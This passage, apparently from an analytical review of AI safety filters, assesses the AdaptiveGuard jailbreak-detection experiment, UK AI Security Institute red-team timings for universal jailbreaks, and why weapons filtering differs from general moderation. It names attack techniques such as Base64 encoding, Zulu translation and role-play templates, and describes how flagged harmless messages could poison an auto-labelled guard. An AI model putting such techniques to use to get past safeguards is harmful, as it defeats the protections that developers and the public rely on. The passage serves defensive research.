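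The test may make detection look easier than it is. The ordinary prompts in the training data were all under 100 characters, while many jailbreak templates are much longer, so the detector could identify some attacks by length alone. It was also trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, some of which may have resembled the test attacks.

Yang and colleagues then updated the guard with the detected jailbreaks, one at a time, and tested it on 50 held-out examples of the same attack. AdaptiveGuard reached its best score after a median of two updates, and LlamaGuard needed four. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longer to learn than role-play templates. When a single copy of AdaptiveGuard was trained on all ten attacks in sequence, it blocked every held-out example of each attack after training on that attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that it also retains what it learnt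 from earlier attacks, but they describe testing it only on the most recent one.

Two updates are enough to learn what a template looks like, but probably not to learn how to find a harmful request inside one. To tell which AdaptiveGuard had learned, Yang and colleagues would have needed to test it on harmless requests in the same templates, which they did not do. They did test it on ordinary prompts after the updates. Its F1 score stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard, but AdaptiveGuard had an advantage because the prompts came from the dataset it had trained on.

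A real service would also have to decide how to label the prompts it learns from. In the experiment, every update used a genuine jailbreak. In practice, a detector like this might also flag a harmless message in Swahili. If the system automatically labelled it unsafe, the guard could learn to block Swahili speakers, and an attacker could cause this by sending many such messages. Human labelling would avoid the problem but slow the updates.

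### How long experts need

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a rough measure of whether defences are improving. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's red-teamers jailbroke the first for biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

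Seven hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme. The two figures come from different people attacking different systems, so they don't show which system was stronger. Both measure how long it takes to find an attack, not to copy one.

The institute attributes this progress mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards. In a public competition, a model's score on GPQA explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute also says a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot, which fits the argument for safety-capability parity.

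Attackers improve too. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. He thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

### Are weapons easier to filter than everything else?

Most of this progress concerns biological and chemical weapons, so it may not carry over to general moderation. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful topics. He attributes the difference to the company's investment in preventing biological misuse, so the same effort might have achieved similar results on other topics.

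There are still good reasons to think weapons are an easier case. A developer can write fairly specific rules for a narrow domain and generate training examples for all of them. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that topics with few harmless uses are easier to block without disrupting legitimate work. Few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, whereas violence and sex appear in novels, news reports and medical questions.

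The attacker's task is harder as well. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which a weapon requires $N$ steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the attacker needs a detailed answer for every step and the steps are independent, the chance of success is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. In general moderation, a single offensive answer may count as a failure, and an attacker with the same 60% chance per attempt would get one within two attempts 84% of the time. The weapons calculation understates the attacker's chance if one strategy works for every step, since the successes are then not independent, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

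A narrow filter can also place most of its burden on a small group. If biologists send 1% of a service's traffic and receive all the flags from a filter that flags 0.05% of the total, the filter interrupts 5% of their requests. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders often need the same help, as in the Fable 5 case. The overlap between harmful and legitimate requests probably matters more than how narrow the domain is.

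Extending the approach to general moderation would multiply the false positives. If an operator ran 20 separate filters, each flagging a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would flag 1%. A shared classifier could reduce the computation, but it would need rules for many topics on which reasonable people disagree. But most failures in general moderation do less damage than a detailed answer about weapons, so it is more often acceptable to wait for the first successful attack and then retrain the filter.
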